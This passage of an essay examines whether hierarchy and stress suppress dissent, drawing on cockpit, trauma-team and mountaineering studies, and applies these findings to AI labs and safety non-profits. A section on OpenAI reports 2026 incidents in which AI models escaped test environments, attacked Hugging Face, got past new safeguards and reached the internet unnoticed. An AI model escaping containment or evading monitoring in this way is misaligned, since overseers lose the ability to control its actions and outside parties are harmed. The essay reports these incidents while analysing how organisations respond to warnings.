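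If the theory holds in a cockpit, a first officer in an emergency will defer more and the captain will listen less. On a rival view, the first officer will still defer more, but the captain should listen more, because danger makes captains want more information too.

*Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) reviews earlier experiments, which mostly found that juniors defer under stress. Hamblin found in 1958 that groups accepted their leader's suggestions more readily when stressed. Torrance saw the same in military teams, but their leaders also felt more need to ask for other people's judgement. In Lanzetta's four-person groups, stress brought more discussion and more requests for opinions, and members competed less for the lead.

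### Lieutenant Webster and the tear gas

Driskell and Salas tested the two views on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student believed he was working with a partner shown live on closed-circuit television, but the partner was a man on videotape. Some students were told he was Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others that he was Seaman Webster, whom they outranked.

The students saw 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns, and had to say which pattern contained more white. Each student made a choice, saw Webster's choice, and then gave a final answer. People in earlier tests had picked each pattern about half the time, so a student had little to judge by except his own impression and Webster's rank. The researchers made Webster disagree on most slides.

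To create stress, the researchers told some of the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task, and that only their own final answers would count as the team's score. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents, but the researchers released no gas. The table gives the share of disagreements in which students switched to Webster's answer.

| | No stress | Stress |
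|---|---|---|
| Student outranks Webster | 26.7% | 40.5% |
| Webster outranks student | 43.0% | 58.9% |

Stress made students of both ranks more willing to take Webster's answer, by 14 percentage points for the seniors and 16 for the juniors. With about twenty students in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference between those two increases. But the threat-rigidity view predicts that stress makes seniors less willing to take advice, and these seniors became clearly more willing.

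Driskell and Salas offer two explanations. People who cannot check an answer against a fact compare it with someone else's, and they may want to do this more when a mistake would be serious. They may also want to share the responsibility. A captain who listens for that second reason might accept bad advice as easily as good. The experiment can't show whether stressed seniors made better decisions, because the slides had no right answer.

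The experiment also doesn't show whether juniors would speak up under stress. It measured how people use advice, and Webster's answer appeared automatically, whereas a first officer has to volunteer his. A junior who trusts his own judgement less under stress has less reason to offer it. The formula for speaking up, p × q × L > c, shows how this could cancel the captain's greater openness. Let q, the chance that the captain heeds a warning, be the share of disagreements in which the seniors gave way. If p, the junior's belief that he is right, is 0.3 and L is 100, stress raises the expected benefit of speaking from 8 to 12, which exceeds a cost of 10. If stress also lowers p to 0.2, the benefit falls back to 8 and he stays silent, even though the captain is more willing to listen. A share of checkerboard answers is only a stand-in for a captain's attention, but the same thing could happen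 with other numbers.

Driskell and Salas acknowledge that the stress in their experiment was unusual. In a cockpit emergency, the crew can end the danger by solving the problem, but participants could not protect themselves from the gas by answering the checkerboard questions well. The experiment also varied danger and responsibility together, so we can't tell which mattered. Neither is the same as a shortage of time, because a crew with thirty seconds to act may badly want advice but not have time to hear it.

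Their one practical conclusion is that training should change the behaviour of both ranks. They cite research on race relations in which Katz gave assertiveness training only to lower-status members, who then took part somewhat more. The higher-status members reacted with considerable hostility. In another report they cite, a captain answered a copilot's repeated advisories with "Just look out the damn window". Their conclusion agrees with the hospital trials, in which training only the juniors achieved little.

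### Pressing on with the plan

Threat rigidity could also explain why crews continue with a plan after conditions have changed. At Portland the captain kept checking the landing gear and preparing the cabin when fuel had become the greater danger. He focused on one problem and kept to a familiar procedure, much as the theory predicts. But he did not seem frightened about the fuel, so the landing gear problem may simply have absorbed him.

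Pressing on is also an omission, and omissions were the captains' errors that most often went unchallenged in the accidents the NTSB reviewed. But accident records can't show how often stress makes crews press on.

*Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review of the threat-rigidity research, accepts that falling back on learned responses can work, but finds them often unsuitable for a large and unforeseen threat. A pilot who has rehearsed an engine failure many times should do what he rehearsed. The same logic suggests teaching crews to call out a bad approach until the call is a habit, so that stress makes it more likely. Plotnick and Turoff (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, name CRM among the ways to make responses less rigid, though they base this on a synthesis of theory and earlier findings, not on a trial.

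### More summits and more deaths

The best-known evidence for hierarchy comes from mountaineering. Eric Anicich and his colleagues studied 5,104 Himalayan expeditions between 1905 and 2012, according to the German broadcaster DW. The data cover 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers also died on the way.

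The researchers controlled for weather and other conditions, attitudes to risk, and features of the expedition and the country. INSEAD, a business school, reports that the pattern appeared only in groups, not among solo climbers. If hierarchical countries merely produced bolder or better-equipped climbers, solo climbers should have shown the pattern too.

Anicich and his colleagues think hierarchy helps a group coordinate but discourages lower-ranking members from sharing what they know. They also surveyed expert climbers from 27 countries, who expected a hierarchical culture to improve coordination but reduce psychological safety and information sharing. The climbers' answers are informed opinions, not observations of how teams communicated on expeditions.

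Hierarchy could also lead to more summits without improving coordination, if juniors keep their doubts to themselves. Suppose the weather worsens for ten expeditions. In five of them a junior's doubt reaches the leader, and all five turn back. In the other five the juniors stay silent and the expeditions go on. Four reach the summit, and one loses a climber. The five that went on have more summits and more deaths, although nobody in them climbed better. Silence alone could therefore produce both results, and then the summits would not be evidence that hierarchy helps.

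A national score also says little about a particular leader, as the answers of the European pilots suggested.

### The average team

Greer, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, pooled 54 studies of 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.08, and were slightly less able to keep working together, at −0.11. If performance and hierarchy follow a bell curve, a team with more hierarchy than usual has about a 47 per cent chance of performing better than the median team, compared with about 53 per cent for a team with less, a difference a manager could easily miss.

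Hierarchy did harm through conditions that encourage conflict. The expected improvement in coordination did not appear, and hierarchy helped no more on complex or interdependent tasks than on others. It did more good when the task was ambiguous. This exception matters for emergencies because they often begin with nobody sure what is wrong, and someone has to decide what the team will try first.

Hierarchy did more harm in teams whose members had different skills, as they do in an operating theatre, and in teams whose ranking could change. Greer and colleagues had also reported more harm in teams whose membership kept changing, but they withdrew that claim after correcting a coding error. Their data therefore no longer support the worry that hierarchy is especially harmful in aircrews because they may fly with different colleagues every week.

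### Who leads in a trauma bay

At one American trauma centre, leadership of a team changes hands within minutes while the doctors' ranks stay fixed. For *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) interviewed 33 staff there and spent about 250 hours watching teams treat some 175 patients. Three doctors can lead, one at a time. In order of seniority, they are the attending surgeon, a fellow doing an extra year of training, and a resident assigned to the patient. The attending can take over from either of the others at any moment, but they can't take over from the attending.

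Klein and colleagues use the term *dynamic delegation* for senior doctors handing leadership to juniors and taking it back when needed. In one case, the attending sat eight feet from a car crash victim's bed and left the fellow in charge. When the patient moaned in pain, the attending got up, questioned the fellow, and ordered tests and procedures, then sat down again and let the fellow lead. Senior doctors were more likely to take over when a patient's condition was urgent or unfamiliar. They delegated more when they trusted the junior, and when they trusted themselves to repair the junior's mistakes. One fellow described giving residents "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient".

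Threat rigidity predicts that in an emergency control moves upwards and information narrows. Control does move upwards here, but information need not narrow with it. The attending asked the fellow questions before he gave an order. CRM relies on the same separation, since the captain keeps command while the crew keeps giving him information.

The trauma centre also had safeguards that most hierarchies lack. Written routines covered the first minutes of treatment, so everyone could recognise a departure from them. Experienced nurses watched the residents, told them directly when they were going wrong, and fetched the attending if necessary. Residents complained every month that the nurses had too much power, but the senior doctors sided with the nurses. Fixed ranks are easier to copy than the nurses' freedom to intervene, and a centre that copied only the ranks would lack that safeguard.

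Greer and colleagues' pooled studies found more harm when a hierarchy could change, which seems to conflict with the trauma centre findings. The difference may be in what changes. At the trauma centre, everyone knows who outranks whom, and only the task of leading moves from person to person. People have no reason to fight over rank because no one can gain it that day.

Klein and colleagues saw few conflicts or errors, but they watched from ten feet away and could not have caught every medical mistake. They also did not compare patients' results with those of centres run differently. They showed their later interviewees a draft of the findings and asked whether it was right, which encourages agreement. The trauma centre they studied was one of the best in the world, with unusually strong nurses. The study is good evidence that junior staff can speak freely when one person leads at a time,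 but weak evidence that this arrangement saves lives.

### Minutes and years

Nearly all the experiments concern short periods of urgency, and there are reasons to doubt that their results apply to a pandemic, a company's fight for survival or a race to build advanced AI, which can last for years. A team at the trauma centre, by comparison, usually finished with a patient in 15 to 60 minutes.

The usual argument for letting one person decide is that time is short. The management scholars Vroom and Jago, whose model Klein and colleagues cite, advise leaders to decide alone when time is short and to consult others when it is not. An organisation in its third year of urgency has time for an hour-long meeting, even if everyone still feels rushed. A lack of time then no longer justifies skipping consultation, though people may keep skipping it out of habit.

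A short emergency also has a clear end, when people can hand authority back. The attending sat down again because the patient no longer needed him. Years of urgency have no such clear point, and a leader who took extra control at the start can always point to the next deadline as a reason to keep it. Driskell and Salas cite a historical study by Hertzler, who found that nearly every dictatorship he examined had followed a period of stress or emergency. His study can't show how often emergencies lead to a dictatorship, because he started from dictatorships and didn't count the emergencies that didn't lead to one.

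Juniors can also put off speaking up when the danger is slow. A first officer who waits until tomorrow may be dead, but someone on a long project can nearly always wait another day with little harm. Suppose a bad plan does one unit of harm a day, the junior is 30 per cent sure that the plan is bad, the leader would listen half the time, and speaking up would do the junior 10 units of personal harm. The expected benefit of speaking today instead of tomorrow is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 units, far less than 10, so he waits, and the calculation is the same the next day. After a year he has given up an expected benefit of about 55 units, even if nobody has frightened him.

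Studies of organisations under long strain mostly measure things other than deference. Asija and Ringov found, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, that firms which feared losing knowledge could become more rigid in their research and development. This fits threat rigidity over a longer period, though a firm's research programme can be rigid whether or not its staff argue. Amabile and Conti (1999) studied how the setting for creative work changed in a firm that was cutting staff, not whether people contradicted their managers. Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues (2012), in *Managerial autism*, applied threat rigidity theory to Australian firms that grew fast between 2005 and 2010, where much of the stress came from inside the firm and was often welcome.

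Comparisons of countries during the coronavirus pandemic offer some support for hierarchy in a long crisis. Güss and Tuason (2021), in *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill*, linked individualist and egalitarian values to more deaths, after adjusting for wealth, age, body weight and other differences between countries. *Socio-Cultural Values Are Risk Factors for COVID-19-Related Mortality* likewise found fewer deaths in societies with more traditional attitudes to authority. However, countries counted deaths differently. Hierarchy may help a population carry out sensible public health orders, but these comparisons don't show whether it helps anyone notice a bad order or tell a minister that it is wrong.

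A long wait can leave a team unfit for the short emergency that follows. The National Academies, which advise the US government, point out that tank crews may spend several days in a cramped, badly ventilated vehicle before combat and then have to communicate and act together at once. They may be tired when a warning matters most.

The closest evidence on whether people speak up under lasting pressure is the survey that linked job strain to lower psychological safety among intensive care staff, but it can't show that strain was the cause. Airline crews also named operational pressure among their main reasons for staying silent, but the pressure of a late flight lasts only hours.

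## Does deference suppress dissent in AI safety organisations?

Deference clearly affects what people in AI safety believe. It is harder to show that deference stops them from voicing disagreements they already have, and in 2026 many of them publicly criticised their own industry. At least one laboratory dismissed its staff's warnings before a serious incident, but it cited its release schedule as the reason, and it was also slow to listen to outsiders.

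AI safety organisations are the laboratory safety teams, research non-profits, funders and policy groups that work to reduce risks from advanced AI. The laboratories are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI systems.

The fear that these organisations silence dissent combines four claims: people may adopt the beliefs of senior figures, people may disagree but keep quiet, leaders may ignore the disagreements they hear, and urgency may make any of this worse. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Teaching a researcher to speak up would not help if she has already adopted her director's view, because she has no objection to raise. Similarly, the Alberta students who missed the dirty gloves had nothing to report.

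### Borrowed beliefs

People in AI safety have argued about deference for years, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where they discuss AI risk. Much of the argument is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years and founded a research institute to study them.

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025), a researcher, writes that he thinks he deferred too much. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. When people asked why, he explained how it would help people to understand and control an AI's values. He still thinks that explanation was true, but it was not his main reason. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

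Benson-Tilsen believes that many others did the same. As a result, he argues, the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He suspects the same thing is happening with forecasts. Most of the field's resources now go to work that assumes AGI will arrive within a decade, and he thinks fewer people hold that view for their own reasons than it seems.

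*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticises the influence of "Death with Dignity", a post in which Yudkowsky said everyone is virtually certain to die soon. The post contained little argument, and the essay attributes its influence to the weight readers give its author. *Epistemic deference* quotes Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, on how he decided which problems matter most. He said he mostly had not thought about it himself but had made friends with people whose judgement he trusted and "let them convince me".

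Nobody has measured how common deference is in AI safety organisations. Still, AI safety communities prize independent thought, so people in them have little reason to falsely admit that they took their opinions from others.

Borrowed opinions make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose ten researchers answer a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If all ten independently answer "yes", the odds that they are right are (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are only 2.3 to 1. Benson-Tilsen, in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, lists such information cascades among the dangers of deference. He recommends that people still defer where they must but say so, because a listener who hears "I think so because Yudkowsky does" will count only Yudkowsky's opinion and can examine it.

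### Are newcomers right to defer?

Even critics of deference think some of it is unavoidable. Benson-Tilsen says that becoming an expert on one of the field's strategic questions would take at least a career. *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* includes the reply that nobody, however clever, can hold well-considered views on everything important. A newcomer who checked every argument before starting work would need years to do so.

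A newcomer who defers to a senior researcher is like a first officer who gives way after a captain's reassurance. But a captain can build a record of sound judgement over thousands of landings, and nobody has a comparable record on whether people can control a superhuman AI, because that situation has not arisen yet. A newcomer therefore has much less reason to trust a senior researcher's forecast than a first officer has to trust a captain's reading of a gauge. On a technical matter, such as why an experiment failed, the senior researcher may deserve as much trust as a captain.

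The advice to defer to experts also doesn't specify which experts. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* points out that someone would get very different answers by deferring to the average on a forecasting site, to Yudkowsky or to a typical machine learning professor. Anyone who picks one has already made a judgement about timelines, perhaps without noticing.

Shlegeris argued in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020) that it is often reasonable to act on an argument one has not fully checked, provided one keeps a list of the steps taken on trust. Such a list would help with a problem Benson-Tilsen raised in *Dangers of deference* (2022), that a borrowed opinion comes without the reasons behind it. A researcher who has copied someone's forecast of AGI by 2030 doesn't know which new results should move the date earlier or later, so she has to wait for that person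 to change the forecast.

The long-time forum contributor Wei Dai disputed that newcomers had to defer on strategy. In comments on Benson-Tilsen's 2025 essay, he listed judgements of Yudkowsky's that he had thought were obvious mistakes at the time, such as the idea that a small team could win the race to build AI while also making it safe. He had written posts saying so. If that is right, nobody had suppressed the dissent, but readers had given it too little weight. Dai wondered whether the cause was youth, Yudkowsky's confident style, or the fact that an organisation Yudkowsky had founded was paying some of the people who deferred to him. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had felt a stronger obligation not to defer because he was being paid. People are poor judges of how their salary affects their opinions, so his answer doesn't settle whether pay played a part, and Dai had only raised it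 as a possibility.

Selection could also make an organisation nearly unanimous, even if all its members had made up their own minds. People who find the case for AI risk weak rarely apply for jobs in AI safety, and some who come to doubt it leave. Somebody would have to ask recruits for their views before they joined and again a year later to separate selection from deference.

### Contracts and anonymity

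No one appears to have surveyed people in AI safety about staying silent, as Bienefeld and Grote did with airline crews. The evidence that people in AI safety hold back is indirect and mostly concerns what they tell the public.

In June 2024 a group of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Hill reported that six of them remained anonymous. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. According to AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, they asked companies for four commitments:

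- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns
- a culture in which staff can criticise the company to regulators and the public
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The first demand arose because journalists had revealed the month before that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports.

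Such contracts can silence people who feel no deference, because a former employee will hesitate to publish a blog post that could cost her years of pay, whatever she thinks of the chief executive. The agreements did not stop current staff from objecting to their managers. They help explain why outsiders heard so little from inside the laboratories before 2024, but they are poor evidence about what staff told their leaders.

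Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, this is a different kind of reticence, in which senior people hold back from the public. That they share their fears with colleagues suggests that people speak more freely inside the laboratories than their press interviews imply.

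Others spoke openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) counted two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with him. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so its leaders had good reason to want such remarks kept private. However, Hubinger is senior, and a junior engineer could not safely assume the same tolerance.

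### Three open letters

Staff at the laboratories have also dissented in groups. The letters they signed differ in how much signing could cost.

| Letter | Signers | What they asked for | Their employers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn" (2024) | 13, six of them anonymous | An end to companies' restrictions on criticism | The companies were the target |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (2026) | Hundreds at Google and OpenAI | That their own leaders refuse Pentagon demands | Reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon |
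| "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | 1,134 at launch, 267 of them anonymous | That the US government support tools to control the pace of AI | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

The middle letter is the clearest example of staff opposing a decision their leaders might make. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance at home or for killing people without human oversight. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to refuse as well. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that the government's pressure would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". Silence can persist in the same way in a group that mostly disagrees with its leaders, because each member sees the others saying nothing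 and concludes that she is alone.

"Pacing the Frontier" is the largest of the three and the hardest to interpret. The signers warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

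More than a thousand people whose income depends on AI signed a public call for international coordination to pace automated research, which is evidence against the simple view that laboratory staff are silenced. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list from the day of its release, includes 70 comments from signers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets brief, well-meant attention before everyone returns to the race. Signers also disagreed with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous, while Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points to two others who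 doubted the remedy itself. These differences make it unlikely that everyone in the field has copied the same few people.

But many of them risked little by signing, because their bosses agreed with the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers also addressed the government, not their employers. A former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* objected, "It is their company. They could just stop."

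The timing weakens this objection a little. When the letter appeared, 1,134 people had already signed it, and some may not have known that their company would endorse it. Nearly a quarter of them stayed anonymous, including many at Anthropic and OpenAI. The list doesn't record why, but they may have feared their employers, strangers on the internet, or trouble with a future job.

The share of staff who signed is also hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count of signatures as a share of each company's LinkedIn headcount: 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about AI, but its chief executive had signed, so some of its staff may have signed out of deference to him.

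Meta's 62 signers took a greater risk. On the day the letter appeared, their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist had signed, which gave the others some protection, but they were still disagreeing with Zuckerberg.

The letter's wording also hid some of the dissent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, complained that the signers were "softpedaling" the danger. He objected, for example, to the opening statement that a better future "is not guaranteed". Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was soft but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signers, and fewer important ones. Both may be right, and the effect resembles mitigated speech in a cockpit. Coxon, whose name is on the July list, resigned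 six weeks later, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that they were gambling with people's lives. Anyone judging his views from the letter would have badly underestimated his disagreement.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

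The employees had warned about the right problem, which was whether anyone would notice a model misbehaving. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its records and found other cases in which models had reached the internet unnoticed. The report describes the employees as ignored, but in the terms that Pandolfo and colleagues use for cockpit recordings, the executives' answer falls between declining and dismissing. They gave a reason, but it was about the schedule and did not address the employees' concern. They also seem to have named nothing that would change their minds. They stayed with their own task, as the Kalitta captain did when he was looking for his strobe.

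It is less clear that rank played a part, because OpenAI also treated outsiders this way. Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems, and its chief information security officer called the lengths they had gone to "pretty sad". He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a report from a security non-profit, the Objective-See Foundation, stalled in OpenAI's official scheme until one of the foundation's analysts contacted friends at the company. Neither group worked under anyone at OpenAI. A company that is slow to heed both outside experts and its own employees probably has a general problem with listening, which making its staff less deferential would not solve.

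The story rests on emails that the reporters saw and on employees who spoke without permission. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company takes safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and recognises that it needs to move faster on security. The warning may have been less unusual than it looks in hindsight, because in a company of some ten thousand people, somebody will have worried in writing about most things that later go wrong. Judging the executives fairly would require knowing how many similar warnings they received and how many they acted on.

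OpenAI did act on a later set of concerns. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got past new safeguards and reached the internet. A few days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. These researchers may have made a better case than the two who sent the emails, but more probably OpenAI's executives found such concerns much harder to set aside after a public scandal. The decision shows that staff can stop a release, though in this case it probably took a scandal.

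The evidence from Anthropic is more favourable, and some of it comes from its best-known critic, Jacob Coxon, who resigned in protest. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. His statement carries weight because he had every reason to mention an ignored warning if he knew of one, although he had been there for only four months. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests. It is not known whether anyone there had warned of this, and the lack of press reports could mean that leaders listened, that nobody objected, or that nobody talked to a reporter.

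### Urgency and the race

OpenAI's reply to the two employees is the most direct evidence that urgency makes leaders worse listeners, since the executives themselves gave the release date as their reason. Several people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" described the same pressure. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Hadfield said the pace pushes laboratories to cut corners on safety. These complaints are about too little time for safety work, and they don't show the increase in deference that the theory of threat rigidity predicts.

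The race may also persuade people that their own company has to win it. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report, translates Coxon's resignation thread at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not taken the risks to heart. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the risks well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first.

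Staff who accept this argument have an answer to almost any objection. Suppose an employee thinks the next step carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If her company slows down, she expects the risk to fall to 1 per cent, unless a more careless rival takes the lead, in which case it is 4 per cent. Slowing down is safer only if the chance r that the rival takes over satisfies

4r + 1 × (1 − r) < 2

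which means that r must be below one third. An employee who puts r at a half will conclude that her company should press on, and she will not object. Nobody has silenced her or pulled rank. Her silence depends on a factual belief about rivals, and if she took that belief from senior colleagues without checking it, deference has done its work long before the moment when she might have spoken.

In arguing against the race, Coxon mainly disputes that belief. He argued that people use an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster, and that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible. Both points lower r in the example. His opponents can reply that a promise to slow down is hard to verify and that Chinese laboratories have not made one. This disagreement about coordination may explain more of the silence in laboratories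 than fear of the boss does.

Urgency can also make people speak up. Crews on accident recordings often raised hazards when the danger was obvious, and dissent in AI was most visible in the summer of 2026, when models were breaking out of tests. Urgency might therefore increase the number of warnings while making leaders less likely to heed each one. The events at OpenAI fit that pattern, but one company in one year is too little evidence to establish it.

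Coxon also asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down and tell themselves that it is happening anyway. This attitude resembles that of the junior on a slow project who can always wait another day.

### Laboratories, non-profits and funders

Dissenters risk different things depending on where they work, and at a laboratory they mostly risk money. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (become his to keep). Suppose an employee has $2 million of equity still to vest and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a critical post would get her dismissed. On average, the post would cost her $100,000. She will also own shares whose price depends on what the public thinks of the company, which gives her a reason to stay quiet even if her job is safe. However, a well-known engineer can usually find another job quickly, and a laboratory that dismissed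 someone over safety would attract bad publicity.

A researcher at a small non-profit has no equity. If the same 5 per cent risk would cost her six months' pay at $100,000 a year, her expected loss is $2,500, a fortieth as much. But this estimate excludes the effect on her references. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. In a field that small, the director she contradicts may know everyone who could hire her next, and may later sit on the panel that judges her grant. Universities protect some dissenters with tenure and send their papers to strangers for review, but a young non-profit usually does neither.

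Someone who works at a non-profit is more likely than a laboratory engineer to have chosen the job because she admires the person who runs it. At non-profits, this makes it a greater danger that staff will adopt their leader's beliefs than that they will keep objections to themselves. The evidence also suggests this, since the accounts of deference come mainly from people in Yudkowsky's circle, whereas the reports of ignored warnings come from a laboratory.

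Suppressed dissent is hardest to see around funders. A researcher who doubts that AGI will arrive within a decade can guess that a funder who expects it by 2030 will prefer projects that produce results quickly, so she proposes one of those. She has not lied and the funder has not rejected anything, but he never sees the application she would otherwise have written, and he may read the many applications that share his assumptions as independent support for them. No published account shows how often this happens. Funders' own staff face the ordinary pressures of employment, and outsiders know even less about their disagreements than about those in laboratories.

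### What nobody has measured

Most of the first-hand accounts come from people who resigned, talked to reporters or like to write essays. People who leave are more likely than their colleagues to have had a bad experience, and employees whose managers listened to them have little reason to speak publicly. Confidentiality hides most of the remaining evidence, including arguments that dissenters won. The accounts can also understate the problem, because they leave out people who stayed, kept quiet and regretted it.

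Laboratories and non-profits could find out more with an anonymous survey asking staff what they believe about a disputed question, such as whether the next model is safe to release, what they have told their managers, and what they think their colleagues believe. If 60 staff out of 100 had doubts but only 15 had mentioned them, silence would be a problem. If the 60 also guessed that only 20 of their colleagues shared those doubts, they would be in the position that the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" described. If hardly anyone had doubts, the organisation would still need to ask how many staff had checked the arguments themselves and how many had relied on the same two or three people.

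## Which of these norms would work in an AI safety organisation?

An AI safety organisation could use most of what airlines teach about raising and answering concerns. Its leaders can invite challenge, its staff can accept a duty to state their doubts, and anyone who overrules a doubt can give a reason. The last step of the two-challenge rule, in which the junior takes control, is much harder to apply outside the cockpit, because it requires a hazard that somebody can check and most disagreements about AI strategy don't involve one.

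Nobody appears to have tested these norms in an AI safety organisation, so any answer depends on how similar such organisations are to aviation and surgery. The French trial of team training in surgery found no clear benefit, which is a reason for caution. Medical writers still disagree about whether aviation was a good model for medicine. Cristancho (2024), in *Why It's Time to Reawaken Our Debates on the Aviation Analogy*, asks people in health care to re-examine a comparison they have grown comfortable with. *Safety in Healthcare*, a review that favours borrowing airline methods, notes that some medical teams reject the comparison.

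### How the settings compare

AI safety organisations make at least two very different kinds of decision. A laboratory preparing to release a model has a release date, test results and somebody who signs off the release. A group choosing its research strategy, for example whether to assume that AGI will arrive by 2030, may have none of these.

| | Cockpit | Operating theatre | Releasing a model | Choosing a research strategy |
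|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a mistake shows | Seconds to an hour | Minutes to weeks | Days to months | Years, or never |
| Can someone check a concern on the spot? | Usually, on an instrument | Often, on a scan or monitor | Sometimes, by rerunning a test | Rarely |
| Agreed procedure to depart from | Detailed | Partial | A safety framework, sometimes without numbers | Almost none |
| Who is in command | The captain | The surgeon, though the anaesthetist decides some things | An executive, not always a named one | A director or funder |
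| People involved | Two or three | About six | Dozens to hundreds | A handful, or a whole field |
| Does the leader share the harm? | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Chances to rehearse | Every year, in a simulator | A few | Possible | Hardly any |

A first officer who says the jet is too fast can point to the airspeed indicator, and both pilots will know within a minute or so who was right. A researcher who says her institute is working on the wrong problem may retire before anyone finds out whether she was right. Without that feedback, she can't build a record of being right, and her director can't learn that he ignores good warnings. Cockpits also have voice recorders, so investigators can check what each person said. An organisation with slow feedback has to make its own record by writing down the concern, the date and what the person expects to happen, so that someone can compare the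 prediction with the outcome two years later.

A first officer can also quote the 1,000-foot rule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of AI companies, reports that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides. A researcher at such a company has no number to cite and may not know whose decision she is challenging.

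Group size matters because people are less likely to answer a concern when it isn't clearly addressed to them. A captain can hardly doubt who the first officer is talking to in a two-person cockpit, but nobody in particular has to answer a concern posted in a channel of two dozen people.

A captain who ignores a warning may die in the crash, while a surgeon who ignores one is in no physical danger. An AI executive's risk is somewhere in between, because a catastrophe could harm him too but a smaller failure would mostly hurt strangers. He also gains more than his staff do from a successful release, so he can sincerely read the evidence differently from someone without his shares. When he rejects a warning, he therefore needs to give reasons that other people can check.

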